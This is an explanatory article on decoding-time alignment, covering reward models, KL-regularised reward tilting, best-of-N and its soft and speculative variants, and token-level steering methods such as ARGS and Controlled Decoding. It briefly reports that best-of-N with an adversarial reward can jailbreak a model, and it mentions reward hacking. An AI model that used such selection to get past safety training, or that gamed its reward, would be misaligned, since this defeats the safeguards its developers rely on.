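# Decoding-time alignment with reward models and the choice of scoring models

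## How a scoring model steers a language model's output

Decoding-time alignment methods change what a language model outputs without changing its weights. The language model is called the base model. As it generates text, a second model, the scoring model, assigns numbers to possible continuations, and these scores determine which continuation the system keeps. The continuations are called candidates and can be single tokens, sentences or whole responses. Developers use these methods to make output safer or more helpful, or to fit it to a topic, a tone or one group of users. Often the base model has already gone through instruction training, and the scoring model steers its output further.

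### Next-token probabilities and sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt x and the prefix (the unfinished response so far), the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. The program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

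p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) points out that sampling a response token by token is mathematically the same as sampling one complete response from the model's distribution over responses. Both views are needed because the theory of steering concerns whole responses, while the methods often work on individual tokens.

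Some adjustments, such as temperature sampling, require no second model. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number τ before converting the logits to probabilities. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Temperature only sharpens or flattens the base model's distribution, and probability is a poor measure of quality. Welleck and colleagues recount that in machine translation, exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. They borrow an analogy from coin flipping. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is nothing like a typical run.

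### Reward models and their missing zero

Anything that returns a number can serve as a scoring model, including a toxicity classifier or a word count, but the usual one is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard method. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with one response ranked above the other. OpenAI then took a six-billion-parameter language model, removed the last layer, which produces the token logits, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response.

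The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means the first response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded pairs. A pair in which the winner scores one point higher contributes 0.31 to that average; if the winner scores one point lower, it contributes 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

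The preference labels used to train reward models are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as two labellers agreed. This accuracy doesn't show which labeller was right when two disagreed.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding five points to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and zero does not mark the border between good and bad. InstructGPT's developers set the zero point by convention, shifting their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero.

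The lack of a fixed zero does no harm when a system chooses among candidates for a single prompt, but it matters for rules that compare scores across prompts, such as "send anything below 0 to a human reviewer". *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied this with a task that pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top-scoring 30%. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the mean helpfulness of the kept responses for all six open reward models in the main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages therefore carried information about which prompts had better answers, even in the models trained on pairs, whose loss does not enforce this. A small model that was also explicitly trained on each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.18 points higher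 than a Bradley–Terry model of the same size did. A builder who needs an absolute threshold should fit it to real ratings or start from a scorer trained on them.

### High reward, close to the base model

Training a language model only to maximize reward makes its output less varied, even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain why in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If expected reward is the only objective, the best possible distribution puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response and none on the second best, however good that is. In practice, researchers have seen repetitive text with little variety in tasks from translation to code generation. An imperfect reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but quality does not.

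Most methods therefore share a goal with two terms. Write π for the base model's distribution over responses and q for a candidate replacement. The goal is to choose q so as to maximise

E_q[r(x,y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π), where KL(q ‖ π) = Σ_y q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / π(y|x) ).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from q. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from π. It is zero when the two agree and grows when q puts probability on responses that are rare under π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The number β sets how many points of average reward each additional nat of divergence must add to be worthwhile.

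The problem has an exact solution, and the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes only a few lines. Fix the prompt, and add a Lagrange multiplier λ to force the probabilities to sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log(q(y)/π(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, log q(y) equals log π(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives the reward-tilted distribution:

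π*(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

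Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39, which gives unscaled weights of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives steered probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
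|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a small one approaches plain reward maximisation. C has the highest reward, but at β = 1 it is still only the second most likely output, because its probability under the base model is just 0.1. As β falls, similar gains in reward require more divergence from the base model. Lowering β from 4 to 1 raises the reward by 0.44 points and adds 0.28 nats of divergence, while lowering it from 0.5 to the limit at 0 raises the reward by 0.41 points and adds 1.24 nats.

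Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce the same table, because a constant added to every reward cancels in the rescaling, so the rewards' lack of a fixed zero doesn't matter here either. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a β tuned for one reward model can't simply be reused with another. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability at any β, so steering can only redistribute probability among responses the base model could already produce.

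Notation for steering strength varies, so it is easy to misread a paper or set a parameter wrongly in someone else's code. In the formula above, a larger β means weaker steering. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies the score by a strength λ, so a larger λ means stronger steering. Welleck and colleagues use β in both senses within a few lines.

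### Training the target in, or steering towards it at run time

The formula defines the target distribution but doesn't provide an efficient way to sample from it. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so every practical method avoids computing that sum.

One way to steer a language model is to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then update the language model's weights so that its own samples score well under the two-term goal. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rafailov and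 colleagues' method uses the same tilted formula to train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods change the model's weights, so ordinary sampling produces steered text without a reward model at run time.

Decoding-time methods aim at the same distribution without changing the model's weights. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the task as sampling approximately from the tilted distribution, using only draws from the base model and evaluations of the reward. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N whole responses and returns the one with the highest score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the output distribution of best-of-N converges to the tilted one. Other methods add a weighted score to the log-probability of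 each possible next token. These are rougher approximations, because the exact correction for one token depends on everything that could follow it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the target from the method used to approximate it, which helps diagnose a system that misbehaves. Either the target is wrong because the reward fails to capture what people wanted, or the target is right and the method approximates it badly. More computation can improve a bad approximation, but neither more computation nor a switch from decoding to training will fix a wrong target.

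The routes differ in where they put the criterion. Methods that update weights take little compute to run but, as Mudgal and colleagues observe, make the reward hard to change afterwards. A developer can replace, inspect or switch off a separate scoring model, and can vary its strength from one request to the next. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the economic argument that retraining is expensive and that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. A scoring model can also remain useful after a developer replaces its base model. Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer, which predicts from an unfinished response how good the finished one will be, and found that its benefits carried over to a base model it had not been trained with.

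This flexibility requires more computation on every request, since the system must generate extra candidates, run a second model, or both. It can also require access that the deployer lacks. Methods that re-weight tokens need next-token probabilities, which are increasingly unavailable through commercial interfaces, while best-of-N needs only finished text. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of training costs as an advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. This advantage is only partial when steering with a reward model, because the base model needs no training but someone still had to collect the preferences and train the scorer.

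The idea predates reward models for chat assistants. *Plug and Play Language Models*, or PPLM (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), steered an unmodified GPT-2 with small attribute models, some of which were just lists of on-topic words. At each step, PPLM shifted the network's internal activations in the direction that made the attribute more likely. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) needed only the output logits. Its classifier estimates from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute, and the program multiplies each token's probability by that estimate and rescales, much as in the tilted formula. One test was to write second lines for the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, with correct metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned model 21% and PPLM never. Reward models trained on human preferences were first used for best-of-N,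 in 2020 and 2021. From October 2023, they were also applied during generation. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) used a reward model to re-weight the candidate tokens at every step, Controlled Decoding appeared the same month, and ARGS, another token-level method, followed in 2024.

The builder of such a system first has to decide whether to score whole responses or to intervene in unfinished text, by token or by segment. The next decisions are how strongly to steer and how to detect when a higher score no longer means better output. If several criteria count, they need weights. The builder also has to find or train a scoring model and, before relying on it, check what values it reflects and whether anyone has tampered with it. The assembled system is worth running only if it beats simpler alternatives. It also has to be settled who chooses the scoring model and the weights of the criteria,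 and who is responsible when the model's judgements are wrong.

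## Choosing among whole responses with best-of-N

In best-of-N, the system sends the same prompt to the base model N times, using random sampling so that the responses differ. The scoring model scores each finished response, and the system returns the one with the highest score and discards the others. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling.

### Requirements and cost

Best-of-N needs only finished responses and a score for each, so anyone who can query a model can use or misuse it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that an attacker can jailbreak a model (get past its safety training) by using best-of-N with an adversarial reward.

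Every request requires N generations and N scoring passes, though the user receives only one response. Waiting time rises more slowly than the amount of computation, because a GPU can generate candidates in parallel. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, timed a variant that chooses among candidates for each step of a solution. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raised the time per step from 0.57 to 0.94 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.83 to 1.82 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter model. When the candidates are whole responses, the user also can't watch the answer appear word by word, because the system has to score every candidate before it can return one.

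### Anthropic's selection among parallel attempts

Anthropic described this kind of selection in its announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it launched on 29 September 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real-world programming problems, single attempts solved 77.2%, averaged over ten runs. For its "high compute" figure, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each problem in parallel, discarded every patch that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. The score rose to 82.0%, which removes about a fifth of the failures. The announcement gives neither the number of attempts nor a result for the test filter alone, so the scoring model's share of the gain is unknown.

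Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) described a similar experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude reached 84.8% with a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples. Selection by score kept improving after majority voting, which returns the most common answer, had levelled off. Anthropic did not offer the procedure in the deployed model. Both results come from benchmarks with definite right answers, so they are weak evidence about steering tone or safety in a live product.

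### How far best-of-N moves the output

Best-of-N has an exact output distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ᴺ. If no two different responses have the same score, it follows, as Beirami and colleagues show, that

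p_N(y|x) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

In the earlier example, the three responses A, B and C have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

| N | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
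|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 4.55 |

The last column is the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-N from the base model:

KL ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model depends only on N if the base model has so many possible responses that no two draws coincide. Let u be the share of base-model responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-N returns, which is exactly log N − (N−1)/N.

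Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which earlier papers used as an equality, is only an upper bound, and that the gap between the bound and the true value can grow without limit. In their simplest example, the base model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N approaches always returning the better output. A model that does so is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base model, so the true value never exceeds that, while the formula keeps rising. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at about N = 20.

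The true drift is never larger than the formula's value, so a builder who relies on the formula won't underestimate drift. Published curves that plot reward against this value make best-of-N look slightly worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues also propose a more accurate estimate, but it uses the base model's probability for the returned response, which a text-only interface doesn't supply.

### Diminishing returns and rare answers

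If the response that the scoring model scores higher counts as the winner, best-of-N beats a single base-model response with probability at most N/(N+1), counting ties as half a win. This is because, if N + 1 responses are drawn and one is set aside, that one is equally likely to hold any rank, so it outranks the N given to best-of-N with probability 1/(N+1). The ceiling is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 99.6% for N = 256. True quality may stop rising, or fall, while these percentages increase.

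Scores also rise more slowly as N grows. If the scores for one prompt form a bell curve, the best of 4 averages 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.8, and the best of 256 about 2.8. Going from 16 to 256 therefore takes sixteen times as many samples to add one standard deviation. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence, and a later proof that this rate is an upper limit. Since the divergence grows no faster than log N, each further gain in reward requires many more samples than the one before.

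On tasks with right answers, researchers can measure how much best-of-N could gain from a perfect scorer. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, defines "coverage" as the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, as that number grew over four orders of magnitude. Best-of-N can solve at most this share of problems, and does so only if the scorer ranks a correct answer first whenever the samples include one.

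Best-of-N cannot return a response that the base model never wrote. If the base model gives an acceptable answer with probability p, then N draws contain at least one with probability 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, which is never more than N·p. For p = 1 in 10,000, sixteen draws succeed 0.16% of the time and 256 draws succeed 2.5% of the time. An even chance takes about 6,900 draws. Beirami and colleagues computed a case with five possible outputs in which the best had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence levelled off early and rose again only when N approached 10,000 and the best output began to appear. When none of the draws is acceptable, a better scoring model does not help, and the builder needs a different prompt, a different base model or some training.

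Length makes the problem worse. If a response has ten independent parts and the base model gets each one right half the time, only one response in 1,024 is entirely right, though two or three attempts at each part would usually be enough. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses an idealised version in which the reward is the average score of independent symbols. In this setting, choosing among whole sequences does worse than choosing symbol by symbol, and the gap widens as sequences get longer. Real text is not a string of independent symbols, as the paper notes, but the argument is a good reason to make choices before the response is finished.

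### Comparing scores across prompts

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it still works when a reward model's scale shifts from prompt to prompt, which is common.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, tested the calibration of a reward model they had trained on public helpfulness comparisons. They call a score calibrated if it equals the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that the response beats, so a score of 0.9 should mean the response beats 90% of them. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 random prompts and plotted each score against its rank. On most prompts the scores were far from calibrated, by amounts that varied between prompts. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because Bradley–Terry training does not fix a zero point for each prompt's scores.

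Balashankar and colleagues prove that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the miscalibration does not change which candidate best-of-N selects.

Calibration matters when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. For example, the method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat keeps sampling until a response reaches a set score. If one response in ten reaches it, the procedure takes ten draws on average, beats a single base-model response 95% of the time and moves 2.30 nats from the base model. Best-of-10 also uses ten draws, but wins at most 91% of the time and moves at most 1.40 nats. Rewind-and-repeat gets more reward from the same average number of draws, but it also drifts further from the base model. With a raw score threshold, however, one response in ten may pass on one prompt and only one in a thousand on another, where the system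 would need a thousand draws on average. With a calibrated threshold of 0.9, about one response in ten passes on every prompt.

Calibration needs no new human labels. The developer draws K reference responses to the prompt from the base model, scores them and calculates the fraction that score lower than the new response, with ties counting half. InfAlign used K = 100. By the paper's error bound, every estimate for a prompt is then within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability, which is too imprecise for fine distinctions near the top of the scale. Two candidates that outscore all 100 reference responses also get the same calibrated score, so the developer should still use the raw score to choose between candidates for one prompt.

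A calibrated score measures how a response compares with what the base model usually writes for that prompt. If the base model is bad at a kind of question, its 95th-percentile answer may still be wrong. Calibration discards information about which prompts have good answers, as does subtracting prompt averages in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's pooling task. It is therefore useful for controlling how often responses pass a filter, but not for guaranteeing a minimum quality.

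InfAlign is mainly a way to train a base model for use with best-of-N. Ordinary RLHF optimises the quality of a single sample, which is not quite the right goal if the system will draw several samples and keep one. Balashankar and colleagues calibrated the rewards, put extra weight on the highest ones and trained on the result. This raised win rates under best-of-4 by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summarisation, compared with the best existing training methods.

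### Soft best-of-N

Because best-of-N always takes the top candidate, the number of samples sets both the cost and the strength of steering. Soft best-of-N separates the two. It draws and scores N responses as before, then picks one at random, choosing response i with probability

exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x,yⱼ)/β).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses λ for the parameter called β here. Suppose four draws give A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the system returns C with probability 0.61, B with 0.22 and A with 0.17. As β approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. When β is very large, all four draws are nearly equally likely to be chosen, so the output distribution is almost the same as the base model's.

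This procedure approximates the reward-tilted distribution. Sampling from the base model supplies the base probabilities, the weighted choice supplies the factor exp(r/β), and a sum over the N sampled responses replaces the sum over every possible response. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the target and output distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and that no faster rate is possible in general. In the example with A, B and C at β = 1, the divergence is at most 0.18 nats with 4 samples and 0.05 with 16.

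Stronger steering, which means a smaller β, takes more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees a divergence of at most ε whenever β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4Nε). With ε = 0.1, 16 samples are enough for a β of 0.50, and 256 samples for a β of 0.22. Below those values the guarantee no longer holds and, as with ordinary best-of-N, a good response that the base model rarely writes is unlikely to appear among the samples.

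The value of soft best-of-N depends partly on how success is measured. Beirami and colleagues found that ordinary best-of-N has an almost optimal win rate for a given divergence. Its average reward can be further from optimal. In the running example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.21, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence reaches 1.26. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a three-response case in which ordinary best-of-N stays clearly below the optimal curve until N is about 50. The soft version also favors the very top scores less strongly, which offers some protection when those scores are wrong. Unlike the ordinary version, however, it depends on the size of the scores. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on one prompt as on another, the same β has twice as strong an effect there, so miscalibration affects soft best-of-N even within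 a single prompt.

### Guided Speculative Inference

Drawing many candidates from a large model is slow. Guided Speculative Inference, which Geuter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives most of the writing to a small model. It handles a solution one reasoning step at a time, a step being the text up to the next blank line:

1. The small model drafts N versions of the next step.
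2. The reward model scores each draft in the context of the solution so far. The large model computes how probable each draft would have been under its own distribution. This takes one parallel pass and is much faster than writing the step.
3. The program adds a correction to each reward r: r + β · log(p_large/p_small), where the two probabilities are those of the draft under each model.
4. It picks one draft by soft best-of-N, using the corrected rewards.
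5. If the chosen draft's corrected reward is at least 0.5, the draft joins the solution. Otherwise the large model writes N versions of the step itself, and soft best-of-N picks one of those by its plain reward.

The correction compensates for sampling drafts from the small model instead of the large one. Exponentiating the corrected reward divided by β gives exp(r/β) · p_large/p_small. The drafts occur with probability p_small, which cancels the denominator and leaves the large model's distribution tilted by the reward. This works only if the small model sometimes writes the steps that the large model favours.

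Geuter and colleagues prove that the version without the fallback in step 5 approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. Their experiments used rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05 (20 in the paper's notation, where it multiplies the reward). At those values, the theorem guarantees a divergence below one nat only with more than 10¹⁷ drafts per step, so the case for using the method with 4 or 16 drafts rests on experimental results.

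The tests used two pairs of Qwen models, a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model and five benchmarks: MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM. The first four are all mathematics, and MMLU-STEM adds science and engineering. Because the method tends to produce slightly longer solutions, the last column of the table gives the measured time per step multiplied by the number of steps per problem.

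| Small and large model | N | Seconds per step, large model alone | Seconds per step, guided | Steps the large model rewrote | Time saved per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 4 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 23.3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 16 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 18.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 4 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 12.0% | 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 16 | 1.82 | 1.21 | 8.5% | 26% |

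The guided system was more accurate than soft best-of-N on the small model, and its accuracy was close to that of the large model and sometimes higher. It also beat an earlier method that accepts or rejects drafts on their reward alone, which accepted 95% to 98% of them. With Qwen3 and 16 drafts, the guided system produced 51% more steps per second than the large model, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms.

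The method needs token probabilities from both language models, so it can't be used through text-only interfaces, and the experiments ran three models at once, each on its own GPU. The reward model accounted for much of the running time, so a smaller scorer would probably save more time. The correction can also reject a sound step merely because the large model would have worded it differently. All five benchmarks test reasoning with checkable answers, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to a scorer for politeness or harmlessness.

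## Guiding unfinished text by token or segment

Choosing among whole responses takes more computation as they get longer, so a system can instead choose one token or segment at a time while the base model is generating the response. The scoring model must then evaluate text that may stop in the middle of a sentence, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this incomplete text.

Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models such as GPT-2, LLaMA-7B and PaLM 2-XXS, which are weak by current standards. The results explain why researchers revised the methods, but they don't show how much any method would improve a current model.

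### The ARGS token rule

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a simple rule. At each step, the program takes the base model's k most likely next tokens, appends each one in turn to the prefix, and has a reward model score the result. Each token v then gets the score

score(v) = log π(v | x, prefix) + w · r(x, prefix + v),

where w sets the strength of steering. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest score. The stochastic version draws a token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. The chosen token joins the prefix and the program repeats the procedure.

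Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the extended prefixes have rewards 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4.

| w | Score of first token | Score of second token | Score of third token | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 | first |
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.60 | −1.21 | first |
| 1.5 | −0.54 | −0.30 | −1.01 | second |

The first two tokens tie when log 0.5 + 0.1w = log 0.3 + 0.6w, which gives w = log(0.5/0.3)/0.5 ≈ 1.02. Above that weight, the greedy version picks the second token. It never picks the third, because the third is less likely and has a lower reward than the second. The stochastic version at w = 1.5 and τ = 1 picks the second token 44% of the time and the third 22%.

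Khanov and colleagues tested the rule on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses, then trained a reward model starting from the fine-tuned model. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. That percentage means little, because rewards have no fixed zero and they used the same reward model to steer the responses and to score them. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as ordinary top-k sampling on 54.33%. Because both figures include ties, 54.33% is hardly evidence of a gain over top-k sampling.

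The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Under the exact reward-tilted distribution, stronger steering never lowers the average reward, so the fall suggests that the scores for unfinished text were misleading. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high w favours short-term reward.

The rule calls the reward model k times per token. If each call reprocessed the whole response so far, a 128-token response with ten candidates per step would require about 83,000 token evaluations. *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, or RAD, avoids this with a reward model that processes text in one direction only. Appending a token doesn't change the internal representations of earlier tokens, so the program stores them and processes only the new token, which reduces the count to 1,280. With such caching, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on OPT-2.7b.

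### Why scores for fragments are unreliable

ARGS scores prefixes of a response using a reward model trained on finished responses. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model may give a prefix any score. Bradley–Terry training compares only finished responses, so the scores of prefixes don't affect the training loss. For example, a model could score every finished response correctly and every prefix zero. Its training loss would be perfect, but using it token by token wouldn't steer the base model until the last token.

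Real reward models don't behave like this, because a network generalises from finished text to fragments. But it tends to score a fragment as if it were the whole answer. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) recorded how a reward model's score changed with each sentence of an explanation of statistical variance. The score dropped by 6.13 points after a sentence announcing that a formula would follow, and rose by 4.12 points when the response began to define the symbols. An answer that stopped at the announcement would be bad, but the sentence was a reasonable step towards a good answer, and a token rule based on these scores would steer away from it.

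### What a correct token score contains

The correct score follows from the reward-tilted distribution, under which the probability of a next token v is the total probability of all the responses that begin with the prefix s followed by v. If c stands for a possible completion, then

π*(v | x, s) ∝ π(v | x, s) · Σ_c π(c | x, s, v) · exp( r(x, s+v+c)/β ).

The sum is the average of exp(r/β) over the completions the base model would write. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by β gives a value in the same units as the reward:

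V_β(s+v) = β · log E_c[ exp(r/β) ].

The exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by exp(V_β/β). This is the stochastic version of ARGS with w = 1/β and τ = 1, except that it uses a value averaged over completions instead of the reward of the fragment. Like the sum over all possible responses, this average has too many terms to compute exactly.

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, uses the plain expected reward instead:

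V(s+v) = E_c[r].

Multiplying base probabilities by exp(λV) is provably optimal for a token-level objective that weighs the gain in expected reward from each token choice against the KL divergence of that choice. This objective differs from the one for whole responses. V is the expected reward if the base model writes the rest unaided, while V_β accounts for steering that continues until the end.

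The two values are equal if all completions of a candidate have the same reward. Otherwise V_β is higher, and if the rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², it is higher by σ²/(2β). A difference that is the same for every candidate cancels in the rescaling, so the choice of value matters when rewards vary more across some candidates' completions than others'.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how large the effect can be. One token leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 4.

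| Value used | Token leading to 6 or −6 | Token leading to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 4 |
| V_β with β = 4 | 3.42 | 4 |
| V_β with β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 |
| Best completion (the limit as β approaches 0) | 6 | 4 |

V_β is higher for the variable token once β falls just below 3. If the base model assigns both tokens equal probability and β = 1, the tilted distribution gives the variable token a probability of 79%, while the expected-reward rule of the same strength gives it 2%.

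Rashid and colleagues conclude that a token's value should depend only on its best completion and not on what the base model tends to write, since steering is supposed to improve on that. This is sound if later steering reliably avoids the ending worth −6. If later steering is weak or its scores are noisy, the variable token has close to an even chance of leading to the worst outcome. A builder whose main concern is preventing harmful output has a reason to prefer the expected reward, even though it does not reproduce the tilted distribution.

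### Prefix scorers and blocks

Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train a prefix scorer to predict the expected reward. The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts Yang and Klein's classifier method. The base model writes responses to many prompts, a reward model scores each finished response, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix of the response. Training minimises squared error, which is lowest when the prediction is the mean, so the scorer's output approaches the average reward of the base model's completions.

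The second way, CD-Q, can learn from existing text as long as a reward model has scored it. The training target for a finished response is its reward. The target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's own predictions for every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Correct values at the ends of responses therefore spread backwards to earlier prefixes during training.

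Like CD-FUDGE, RAD trains its reward model to output the final rating at every prefix. But the ratings come from a fixed collection of labelled texts, so the reward model learns what ratings those texts tended to receive, which may differ from the ratings the base model's own continuations would receive.

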